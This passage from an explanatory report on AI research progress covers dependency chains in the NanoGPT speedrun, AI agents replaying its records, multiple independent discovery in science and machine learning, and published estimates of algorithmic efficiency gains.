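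By contrast, record 18 changed a single number. Halving the limit on the size of the scores that the model turns into probabilities, from 30 to 15, reduced the time from 3.57 to 3.4 minutes. Record 18 needed record 9, which had introduced the limit 59 days earlier, but someone could have tried the lower value almost immediately.

### How deep and how wide the speedrun was

Judging by the descriptions of the first 21 records, the longest chains of dependent changes are only about four or five records long. One concerns Muon, another the attention windows, and a third the value embeddings, and contestants worked on all three over the same few months. Even within a chain, some steps could have come in a different order. For example, record 6 split Muon's work among the chips, which didn't require record 4's improvements to Muon.

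METR's April 2026 analysis sorted 77 speedrun records by the source of their ideas, with help from an AI model. Together, the records made training 31 times as fast. Ideas imported from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas invented by contestants 1.6. These factors multiply, so imported ideas account for more than half of the total on a logarithmic scale. Most of these ideas were available before contestants used them.

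Inventions became more common as contestants used up known techniques. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. But difficult ideas also appeared early, such as Muon, which was record 3 and which METR considers a breakthrough.

The delays between records are also a poor guide to serial depth. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account by one of the record-setters, describes about six months in 2025 when the record stayed near three minutes, before falling to 2 minutes 20 seconds by the autumn. The writer, a hobbyist who had been studying language models for six months, came up with most of the improvements and called them fairly superficial. Some used recent research, such as a more accurate version of Muon's core calculation, but the stall seems to have depended more on who was trying than on missing prerequisites.

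In 2026 an AI system called Station found that the program had been ignoring its setting for the size of the attention window. People had missed this bug for months, although they could have fixed it without any new invention.

In July, METR estimated that the records up to April 2026 had taken about 1,650 hours of human work. The estimate combines interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's assessment of the code. One person working 40 hours a week could do that work in about 41 weeks, less than half of the 23 months the contest had taken. The figure excludes most of the research behind imported ideas, and one contributor reported about another 500 hours of thinking and discussion. It still suggests that much of the time between records was not needed for the work.

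Contributors spent most of their hours on ideas that failed. For record 58, one contributor tried about 30 ideas in three days, and only one, a new arrangement of attention heads, worked. Thirty people could have tested these ideas in parallel, one each. According to one contributor, the bottleneck was ideas rather than computing power, though tests on this model need unusually little computing power.

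The speedrun can't show how long dependency chains are across the whole field, because it began with a working transformer. Contestants didn't have to discover attention, pre-training or a way to train deep networks. The contest also keeps the model at nearly the same size. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds no speedrun change that clearly produces large, scale-dependent gains like those from advances such as the transformer. The short chains are therefore evidence about refining an established design, which may be easier to divide into independent pieces of work than finding a new one.

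### Whether separate changes stack

Changes from 38 contributors ended up in one program, so many of them must work together. To set a record, a contestant has to beat a rerun of the current program, which includes all the previous changes. In one case, the program that held the 86.10-second record took 86.74 seconds when a contestant reran it and 86.22 seconds after the contestant improved it. The maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the official time, making the new record 85.58 seconds. This procedure measures how much a change adds to the earlier ones, but doesn't show how much it would have contributed on its own.

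Once people know which changes work, they can also adopt many of them together, without repeating the order in which they were discovered. The speedrun has a second track with a larger model of about 350 million parameters. Gundlach reports that most of that track's progress came from carrying over the smaller model's improvements in essentially one step. Andrej Karpathy likewise moved many speedrun changes into nanochat, a separate program. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says nanochat can beat the original GPT-2 after about three hours of training, for $73.

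But the gains aren't fully independent. A part that helps early in the contest can become wasteful after other parts improve. For example, contestants later removed one attention layer and one of the small networks that follow attention because the time saved outweighed the lost accuracy. Controlled ablations of larger advances also show overlapping gains.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which two AI agents, Codex and Claude Code, worked for two weeks on a track where contestants can change only the optimizer, the model's starting values and related settings. The goal was to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. After about 10,000 runs, Claude Code reached it in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. The agents mainly combined and tuned methods that people had already submitted.

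The agents then removed components one at a time to see which ones mattered. A few were making the best system worse, and removing them, along with some retuning, saved about 20 steps. So the gains from separately found changes often add up, but some changes need to be removed as more are added. When Prime Intellect required the agents to use only new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

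Even agents with all the necessary ingredients could be slow to combine them. The Muon variants NorMuon and MuonEq differ mainly in whether they normalize the update after or before Muon's main calculation, yet Codex first ran MuonEq about 74 hours after NorMuon. Someone who saw only the dates might conclude that MuonEq had required days of preparatory work.

### Replaying the records with AI agents

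*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the early log into 19 tasks. In each, an AI agent received the code for one record and tried to match the next. Without hints, agents based on four models from early 2025 recovered less than 20% of the human speedup on average. With pseudocode, a description and a short paper explaining the change, the best agent recovered 46%.

In a further experiment, the best agent had to build on its own code instead of the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started the second task from the human code, it recovered about 60% of that speedup. The same change can therefore be much harder to add to a different version of the program. This doesn't show that human researchers needed the records in that order, since the agent's mistakes carried over from one task to the next. The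 models tested are also far weaker than those of late 2026.

By April 2026, newer AI agents shared credit with human contributors for four records in the log. One of these agents, *Aster* (2026), cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by making low-level calculations more efficient. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes runs with three other models on the track that counts training steps. Changing the software around each model made little difference compared with the noise in the results.

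METR gave each agent up to $10,000 for models and computing and started it from record 78. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Opus gained most from reallocating training steps among the stages, while GPT-5.5's changes included a faster way to load data. The agents found different improvements from the same starting point, which is evidence of width. METR doesn't report whether the two sets of changes work together, which would directly test stacking.

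Starting agents from older records is less reliable because the models may already know the improvements that followed. In trial runs from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named value embeddings, which were added two records later. Trammell's proposed experiment with larger and larger groups of agents would therefore have to start from a record whose successors aren't in the models' training data.

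## Independent discovery of the same advance at nearly the same time

Two or more teams sometimes make the same advance independently within weeks of each other. Sociologists have long taken such cases as a sign that the advance would have come at about the same time without any one of the teams. Machine learning has many examples, which suggest that few of its advances depended on a particular person. However, such cases can be misleading evidence about whether more teams would have sped up the field.

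### Merton's claim and the Poisson model

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton built the best-known theory of such cases. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He had gone further in 1961, in a passage reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, writing that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that the ones made only once need special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many results that others later found independently.

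Merton saw a gap in his own argument. Historians usually know who made a discovery but not who tried and failed, so they can't tell how many researchers must work on a problem before someone is likely to solve it in a given time. Merton warned that if funders backed only one team per problem to avoid duplication, the discovery might no longer be inevitable.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price put numbers on the idea in 1963. He imagined blindfolded people reaching for apples on a tree. Several people grab some of the apples, and nobody touches others. Call a discovery ripe if all its prerequisites exist, and let μ be the average number of successful attempts per ripe discovery. If the attempts fall at random, the share of ripe discoveries that exactly k teams make follows the Poisson distribution:

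P(k) = μᵏ e^−μ / k!

When μ is 1, nobody makes 37% of the ripe discoveries, exactly one team makes each of another 37%, and two or more teams make each of the remaining 26%. Multiples therefore make up 42% of the discoveries that anyone makes.

| Average attempts per ripe discovery (μ) | Ripe discoveries nobody makes | Multiples among discoveries made | Attempts that only duplicate another |
|---|---|---|---|
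| 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 37% |
| 2 | 14% | 69% | 57% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 97% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.95% | 90% |

At ten attempts per discovery, researchers miss almost nothing, but nine in ten attempts are duplicates. Going from one attempt per discovery to ten takes ten times the effort but yields only 1.6 times as many discoveries, because researchers run out of discoveries that are ready to be made. This is one source of the parallelization penalty.

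Price compared the model with Merton's list of 264 multiples. The right-hand column below assumes 1,000 ripe discoveries and one attempt per discovery.

| Teams that made the discovery | Merton's list | Poisson model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | 368 |
| 1 | Unknown | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the model more closely in 1978. He reports in *Abstracts 1-199* that it predicts almost all of the variation in the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that, if the model is right, a large share of possible discoveries are never made, so scientific progress depends heavily on chance. This is nearly the opposite of Merton's conclusion.

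The model fits well overall because it fits the pairs and triplets, which make up most of the list. It fails for discoveries with six or more discoverers, predicting fewer than one case when Merton had 11. Some discoveries seem to attract far more attempts than they would if attempts were spread at random.

### Large-scale tests

Merton and Simonton relied on cases that historians had noticed, whereas Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiples in citation data. They selected 12,564 journal articles published between 1900 and 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a high disruption score. A paper scores high on disruption if later researchers cite it without citing the older work it built on. Li and colleagues treated disruptive papers as multiples if they had the same most-cited reference. For example, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church both reworked Kurt Gödel's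 incompleteness theorems in the 1930s.

The number of papers per shared reference followed a long-tailed distribution rather than a Poisson one, as did the counts in Merton's list, Simonton's larger list and a database of protein structures. Li and colleagues conclude that Merton's mathematics was wrong but that he was right about inevitability. The long tail supports the first conclusion better than the second. It shows that breakthroughs cluster around certain predecessors, but the sample contains only successful papers, so it can't show how many discoveries were possible but never made.

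The shared reference is also a loose test of whether two papers made the same discovery, because papers can displace the same older work in different ways. Li and colleagues compared the fields of disruptive papers with those of the references they displace and found an overlap in 62% of cases, against 1.5% by chance. But two papers in the same field can still contain different discoveries. The papers are also not always independent. One of the study's main examples is the structure of DNA, which it credits separately to Watson and Crick and to Franklin and Gosling. Watson and Crick, however, had seen X-ray data from Franklin's laboratory.

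For machine learning, the bigger problem is that the dataset leaves out conference papers because researchers cite them differently. Most machine learning research appears at conferences. Even so, in a survey the study uses, the transformer paper is among the ten breakthroughs that a panel of scientists nominated most often.

Munjung Kim, Sadamori Kojaku and Yong-Yeol Ahn (2025) used a neural network to find simultaneous discoveries. It gives each paper one vector for the earlier work that led to it and another, the "future" vector, for the work that followed. Two papers with nearly the same future vector may report the same discovery, though the similarity doesn't show that the two teams worked independently. *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption*, from the University of Virginia, explains that the usual disruption score misses many such pairs because it can rank one paper at the top and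 the other at the bottom if one cites the other.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) applied this method to 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It first found 483,809 pairs of papers from the same year with similar future vectors and no author in common. After Huang required a clear topic and at least three citations from other ICLR papers, 162 pairs remained, and the two papers shared a topic in only 4 of them. Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics, perhaps because preprints spread so quickly that the second team cites the first.

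Surveys and records of unpublished work give a more direct estimate of how often independent discovery happens. According to Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*, a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists implies that another team beat them to about 2.5% of their projects. In structural biology, where teams deposit protein structures in a shared database before they publish, the figure for 1999 to 2017 was 2.9%. If a researcher drops an idea and someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years.

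If one team misses an important idea, another is more likely to find it. Proteins that biologists could expect to yield highly cited papers attracted more teams, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that it goes 20 years without being found again falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that ideas are fairly safe from being lost if they look important in advance, but may depend on one team if their importance becomes clear only later.

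### Cases in machine learning

The recent cases have precise dates because researchers post their papers online as soon as they finish them. The last column gives the time between the first team's result and the second's, which is roughly how much longer the field would have waited without the first team.

| Advance | First public versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 20 December 2013 and 16 January 2014 | 27 days |
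| Neural image captioning | Seven papers, 4 October to 7 December 2014 | 37 days |
| Flow matching | 7 September, 30 September and 6 October 2022 | 23 days |
| Speculative decoding | 30 November 2022 and 2 February 2023 | 64 days |
| Position interpolation | About 20 June and 27 June 2023 | About a week |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning, after o1 | Both 20 January 2025 | None |
| Trainable block-sparse attention | 16 and 18 February 2025 | 2 days |
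| Self-distillation with extra information | Three papers in late January 2026 | Days |

Backpropagation isn't in the table because people discovered it over a much longer period. Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970, and Paul Werbos discussed its use for training models in his 1974 Harvard thesis. David Parker and Yann LeCun each described versions for neural networks in 1985. When Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their version in *Nature* in October 1986, they noted that Parker and LeCun had found variants independently. These three groups reached the method within about two years of each other, but 15 years after Linnainmaa published it.

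The variational autoencoder is a network that learns to generate data, such as images, from a short list of random numbers z. During training, an encoder looks at a real image and outputs a mean m and a spread s for each number, and the computer draws z at random from that range. Backpropagation can't pass through a random draw. The solution is to draw a number ε from a fixed distribution and calculate

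z = m + s·ε.

Because the randomness is now an input, the gradient can reach the mean m and standard deviation s through ordinary arithmetic. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted this method first, and Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind posted it 27 days later. Kingma and Welling acknowledged in a later version of their paper that the DeepMind work was independent. Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla also published a closely related method in 2014.

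Image captioning was the most crowded case. In nine weeks, groups including Baidu, Google, Microsoft, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto posted seven papers on describing photographs with neural networks. Most of them connected an image-recognition network to a recurrent network that generates text. Google's team called the Baidu model very similar to its own, and Stanford's team mentioned several closely related preprints that appeared around the time of its submission. The groups had common starting points in image networks already trained on ImageNet, new collections of captioned photographs, and the encoder–decoder, which had just worked for translation. Oriol Vinyals co-wrote both Sutskever's translation paper and Google's captioning paper. In the simplest designs, the new step was to replace the network that processed the source sentence with one that processed an image.

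Flow matching trains a network to turn noise into an image. The researcher takes a sample of noise x₀ and a real image x₁, picks a random time t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁.

The network takes xₜ and t as input and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the image. To generate a new image, it starts from noise and moves in small steps in the direction it predicts. Xingchao Liu and colleagues reached this method by looking for straight paths between two distributions. Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden reached it by studying random interpolations, and Yaron Lipman and colleagues by generalizing diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise gradually. Lipman's team listed the other two papers as concurrent work with similar training objectives.

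All three papers appeared at ICLR 2023, so they should be in Huang's data. But Huang confirmed a pair of papers as a simultaneous discovery only if neither cited the other, and Lipman's paper cites the other two. Machine learning researchers usually add a note on concurrent work before publication, so this test excludes many of the clearest cases, and the true rate in AI is probably higher than Huang's count suggests. The conference's deadline in late September 2022 also explains some of the timing, because authors often post a paper around the time they submit it, regardless of when they had the idea.

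Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google published speculative decoding, a way to make a trained language model generate text faster, 64 days before Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind, which has the same parent company, published the same method. Leviathan's team later described the DeepMind version as an independent implementation with similar speedups. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the program accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q), so a token with q = 0.5 and p = 0.4 is accepted 80% of the time. After a rejection, the program draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did. Accepted drafts produce each token with probability min(p, q), and replacements make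 up the rest of p, so the text has the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone.

In June 2023, a hobbyist using the name kaiokendev became the first to publish position interpolation, a method that lets a language model process longer texts. Meta's Llama models could process 2,048 tokens, and their output broke down on longer texts because their training had not included higher position numbers. Position interpolation compresses the numbers into the range used in training. To process 8,192 tokens, the program divides every position by four, so that position 8,000 becomes 2,000, and then trains the model briefly on the new spacing. About a week after the hobbyist's post, Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta published the same method and wrote that they had learned of the post just before their release. They added tests on models with up to 65 billion parameters and a mathematical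 explanation of why compressing positions works better than extending them beyond the trained range. The hobbyist could only do this work because Llama's parameters had become available to outsiders a few months earlier.

DeepSeek and Moonshot announced their reasoning models, R1 and Kimi k1.5, on the same day in January 2025. Both companies rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers. Neither searched through a tree of partial solutions or scored each step of the reasoning, though many researchers had expected these techniques to matter. The companies used different formulas to update their models. R1 scored 79.8% and k1.5 scored 77.5% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. The original papers don't cite each other, but both teams knew from OpenAI's o1 that a solution existed, so their work was also a rediscovery.

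The same two companies published similar attention methods within two days of each other that February. DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention and Moonshot's Mixture of Block Attention both divide a long text into blocks, score each block against the current query and apply full attention only to the highest-scoring blocks. DeepSeek's version also keeps a compressed summary of the whole text and a window of recent tokens.

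In late January 2026, three papers proposed using a language model as its own teacher. As the student, the model attempts a task and learns to match the probabilities it assigns to each token as the teacher, when it also sees extra information such as a correct solution or feedback on a failed attempt. Siyan Zhao, Jonas Hübotter and Idan Shenfeld each led one paper. Hübotter also co-wrote Shenfeld's, so although counting by title and date would give three independent discoveries, there were at most two.

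### Common triggers

The gaps in the table are short enough to support one part of Merton's claim. Without Kingma and Welling, the field would probably have had the variational autoencoder a month later. More than one team could take the last step, and in some cases a small team could. The teams worked independently of each other but relied on earlier work. If two teams could each have finished at any time in a five-year period, the chance of their finishing within 30 days of each other is only about 3%. When several teams finish that close together, they have usually responded to a common cause, though in a field with thousands of projects some pairs will coincide by luck.

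Multiple discovery can therefore be evidence of a dependency. In *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, Whitty (2018) attributes some simultaneous proofs to an "unlocking idea". For example, Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made separate advances on the gaps between prime numbers in 2013, after three other mathematicians had broken a long stalemate in 2005. The rush of captioning papers after the encoder–decoder fits this pattern. It suggests that the teams had previously lacked something they needed, although the captioned photographs may have mattered as much as the new method.

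A short gap between independent discoveries also doesn't prove that they came soon after their prerequisites. Whitty describes three independent proofs, all from around 2003, of a theorem about algebraic structures called Moufang loops. All three relied on a classification that had been available since 1987. In machine learning, Mitchell Stern, Noam Shazeer and Jakob Uszkoreit published a method in 2018 that drafted several tokens and checked them together. Speculative decoding added a separate draft model and the acceptance rule four years later. By then language models were much larger and more expensive to run, which gave two teams a reason to work on the problem.

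### Inevitability and width

An advance is inevitable, in Merton's sense, if someone will make it soon even if any one team drops out. A field can have inevitable advances without much width, which is the number of steps open at once, and it can have width without inevitable advances. If ten teams are working on a field's only open step, that step is close to inevitable, though the width is 1. With a hundred open steps and ten teams, the width is 100, but no team will take most of the steps soon.

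Multiples alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases in the Poisson model. If p successful attempts fall at random on W ripe discoveries, the average number per discovery is μ = p/W. When 42% of a field's discoveries are multiples, μ is 1, which could mean 10 successful attempts at 10 discoveries or 1,000 at 1,000. To work out the width, W, a researcher would also need to know how many attempts there were, including those that never became papers. Huang found that 71% of the 24,900 submissions ICLR rejected never appeared on a preprint server or in another indexed publication. Some of these must have been duplicates or near misses, but nobody has counted them.

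Uneven attention makes the inference worse. If 100 successful attempts were spread evenly over 100 ripe discoveries, so that each attracted one attempt on average, researchers would miss 37% of the discoveries. If ten fashionable discoveries instead attracted 9.1 attempts each on average and the other ninety attracted 0.1 each, researchers would miss 81%. Yet multiples would make up 56% of the discoveries they did make, compared with 42% under even attention. Someone who saw that 56% and assumed even attention would estimate about 68 ripe discoveries instead of 100. A high share of multiples can therefore make a field look narrower and more thoroughly explored than it is.

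Attention to topics in machine learning is probably at least this uneven, since companies copy each other's successes and researchers prefer topics that reviewers like. Huang found that ICLR reviewers gave papers on text-to-video generation, vision transformers and diffusion models higher scores than the papers' later influence on the citation network would justify, and underrated papers on active learning and safe reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence, because the influence measure ranks some landmark diffusion papers near the bottom.

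Some duplication is useful. If each team has a 30% chance of solving a problem, a single team will probably fail, but there is an 83% chance that at least one of five independent teams will succeed. Merton added that a published discovery can go unnoticed, and that several versions make it more likely that other scientists will hear of it. But once a step is nearly certain, another team adds almost nothing to the chance of success. Three groups published flow matching within a month, and the first result would have arrived just as early without the other two. The coincidence also does not show that the next improvement to image generators could have come sooner. That improvement might have needed flow matching first, or a team working on flow matching might have been able to find it instead.

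### Selective memory and neglected ideas

People remember multiple discoveries partly because they make good stories. Clancy points out that lists of them can show that multiple discovery happens, but not how often, because nobody compiles a matching list of discoveries made once. In machine learning, several teams had encoder–decoders in 2014, and three groups showed in the first half of 2018 that pre-training on plain text helps with many language tasks. But no other team is known to have published a close equivalent of the LSTM in 1997 or the complete transformer in 2017. The lack of a known equivalent doesn't prove that an advance needed a particular team, since other researchers usually stop working on a problem once they read that it has been solved.

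Ideas that researchers neglected for years are a stronger objection to Merton. If discoveries were inevitable once their ingredients existed, we would expect researchers to adopt important ones quickly. Backpropagation took 15 years to become a common way of training neural networks. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published diffusion models in March 2015, but the method attracted little attention until Yang Song and Stefano Ermon's related work in 2019 and an improved version by Jonathan Ho and colleagues in 2020. Faster chips explain part of both delays, but less of the second, because large image generators of other kinds were already common by 2018.

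Other sciences have many such cases. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) studies papers that went almost uncited for years and then became famous. Researchers in a different discipline were usually the ones who took up the most extreme examples. *Re-inventing Willis* traces mathematical models that people invented repeatedly. One, the branching process, describes how a population grows or dies out when each individual has a random number of offspring. It first appeared in the 1840s, then in the 1870s, in 1922, around 1930 and several times in the 1930s and 1940s. Merton could count these as multiples, and they show both that no single inventor was essential and that a discovery easy enough to make six times can still fail to reach the people who need it.

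Sometimes an idea is neglected because it has no use yet. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations. Whitty reports that most of it was already in an 1870 book by Camille Jordan. Mathematicians had overlooked Jordan's version for more than a century, possibly because the theorem became useful only with the classification of finite simple groups. A dependency graph would show no missing prerequisite for the theorem in 1870, but there was little reason to look for it until the classification was nearly done.

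Communities that lose contact offer a better test of how many steps are open at once than simultaneous discoveries do. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides received each other's journals more than a year late, and the share of their citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%. Clancy describes a study of paper titles that found the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. If only a few steps had been open, both sides should have kept making the same discoveries. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Each side had found things that the other had not, so more steps must have been open than either was taking.

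Machine learning has had no such separation, but rival teams have sometimes solved the same problem in different ways. In May 2017, five weeks before the transformer paper, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a translation system that replaced recurrent networks with convolutions. It scored 25.2 BLEU on English-to-German translation, close to the best earlier systems, and the larger transformer then scored 28.4. Both teams had much the same earlier work to draw on.

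## Estimates of the total efficiency gain from algorithms

Researchers also estimate how much all algorithmic advances together have cut the training compute needed for a given result. They can't observe this total directly, so they usually take the improvement in models over several years, work out how much of it extra compute explains, and credit the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists estimate technological progress, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The share credited to algorithms also includes the effect of anything else that improved over the same years, such as training data.

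### Early estimates for image recognition

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute later models needed to match earlier ones. They retrained well-known image classifiers and compared them with AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet on ImageNet took 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Efficiency improved faster in translation, where a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 encoder–decoder with 61 times less compute, a gain of about 4× a year.

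The estimated gain depends on the target score, and a harder target can make progress look much faster because an old network might need almost unlimited compute to reach it. The choice of target can change the estimate by about a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which describes work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. In 2022 they avoided choosing a target by fitting one formula to many published image models, and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 9 months.

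### The eight-month halving time

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to text. The team, from Epoch AI and MIT, gathered results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. Each had a recorded loss on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text.

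The fit starts from the Chinchilla formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make both go further each year, as if the model were larger and had more text:

L = E + A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β.

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. The other letters are constants. The team chose the values that best fit the recorded losses. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. For example, if effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data doubles every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

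Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. Later writers usually round this to 3× a year.

Epoch AI's summary of the March 2024 preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for this result, while the abstract of the NeurIPS paper by Ho and colleagues gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The narrower interval covers only the uncertainty within the team's preferred formula, while the wider one pools estimates from all the formulas they compared and so includes uncertainty about which formula is right. The team also updated its data between the two versions. The NeurIPS paper reports 6.1 months for the preferred formula alone, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3, and 7.5 months for the pooled estimates. The interval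 of 2 to 22 months corresponds to an efficiency gain of anywhere from 1.5× to 64× a year.

The team divided the improvement between compute and algorithms using Shapley values, a method from game theory, because each factor's contribution depends on which one is counted first. Suppose extra compute alone would cut perplexity from 100 to 40, better algorithms alone would cut it to 70, and both together would cut it to 28. Compute lowers perplexity by 60 points if counted first and 42 if counted second, an average of 51. Algorithms lower it by 30 or 12, an average of 21. Compute therefore gets 71% of the credit for the 72-point improvement.

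For pairs of well-known language models, this method attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to algorithms. The algorithmic share was about 41% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 5% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2 a year later. Developers were increasing compute much faster by then, so the smaller share doesn't mean that algorithmic progress had slowed.

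Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of about 22,000×, while training compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×. As a more direct check, they tracked the least compute later models needed to match two earlier ones, and found that it halved about every 12 months for one and every 17 months for the other. Both rates are slower than the main estimate, though each is based on only a handful of models.

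### Newer estimates and what they hold fixed

A benchmark is of little use for measuring progress once most models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. This became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

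C = k·ln F + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at four sizes. With an average k of 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

Small errors in k change the estimate a lot because k is in the denominator. The k of 0.20 for the Llama 2 family implies a gain of 4× a year, while the k of 0.12 for Llama 3.1 implies 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×, and all of these estimates depend on how twelve models from one company scale.

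*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) estimates the gain without using k. For each score on a combined benchmark, Scher tracked the smallest amount of training compute any model had used to reach it. From 2023 to 2025, this minimum fell by 16× a year at the median score level and by about 60× a year in a weighted average. The rates at individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×. A commenter objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Without them, Scher still got 16× and 44×. The commenter withdrew that objection but not the complaint that the range was too wide to trust.

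Catching up is easier than being first because a developer matching an existing model knows the target is reachable and can train on that model's outputs. Differences between companies can also look like progress over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and scored in the same range with much less compute, but Scher points out that this gap didn't come from a week of algorithmic progress. Scher's overall guess for the catch-up efficiency gain is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

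The efficiency of running a trained model is a separate quantity. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and that algorithms account for a factor of about 3.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | What can change | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | Network and training methods | 1.7× |
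| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | Pre-training methods and data | 3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability score, and the benefit of extra compute | Methods and data, but no distilled models | 6× |
| Scher | Benchmark score | Anything, including learning from stronger models | 16× to 60× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score | The cost of running a model | 3× |

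The rate also depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of open models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pre-training compute. This ceiling hardly moved between periods on four of six benchmarks, but it kept rising on hard mathematics problems. Most periods lasted three months, and a gain of 3× a year is only 1.3× over three months, so the study could have missed slow progress on the other benchmarks. However, the contrast with mathematics is harder to explain if all abilities improve at the same rate.

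Most estimates also miss much of the gain from post-training, because companies rarely disclose how much compute it takes. This gain may be large. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Growth in compute accounts for some of both increases. In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, Anson Ho estimates the total efficiency gain, including post-training, at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

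This uncertainty greatly affects forecasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. Research did not keep accelerating in any of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fastest fifth.

### Selection bias

The 2024 formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. But some are ahead, and being ahead may affect how much data and compute they use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this could bias the estimate. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the benefit of the methods to the data and understates algorithmic progress. Those laboratories might instead use less data because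 they can lead the field without as much, in which case the fit underestimates the benefit of data and overstates algorithmic progress.

Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

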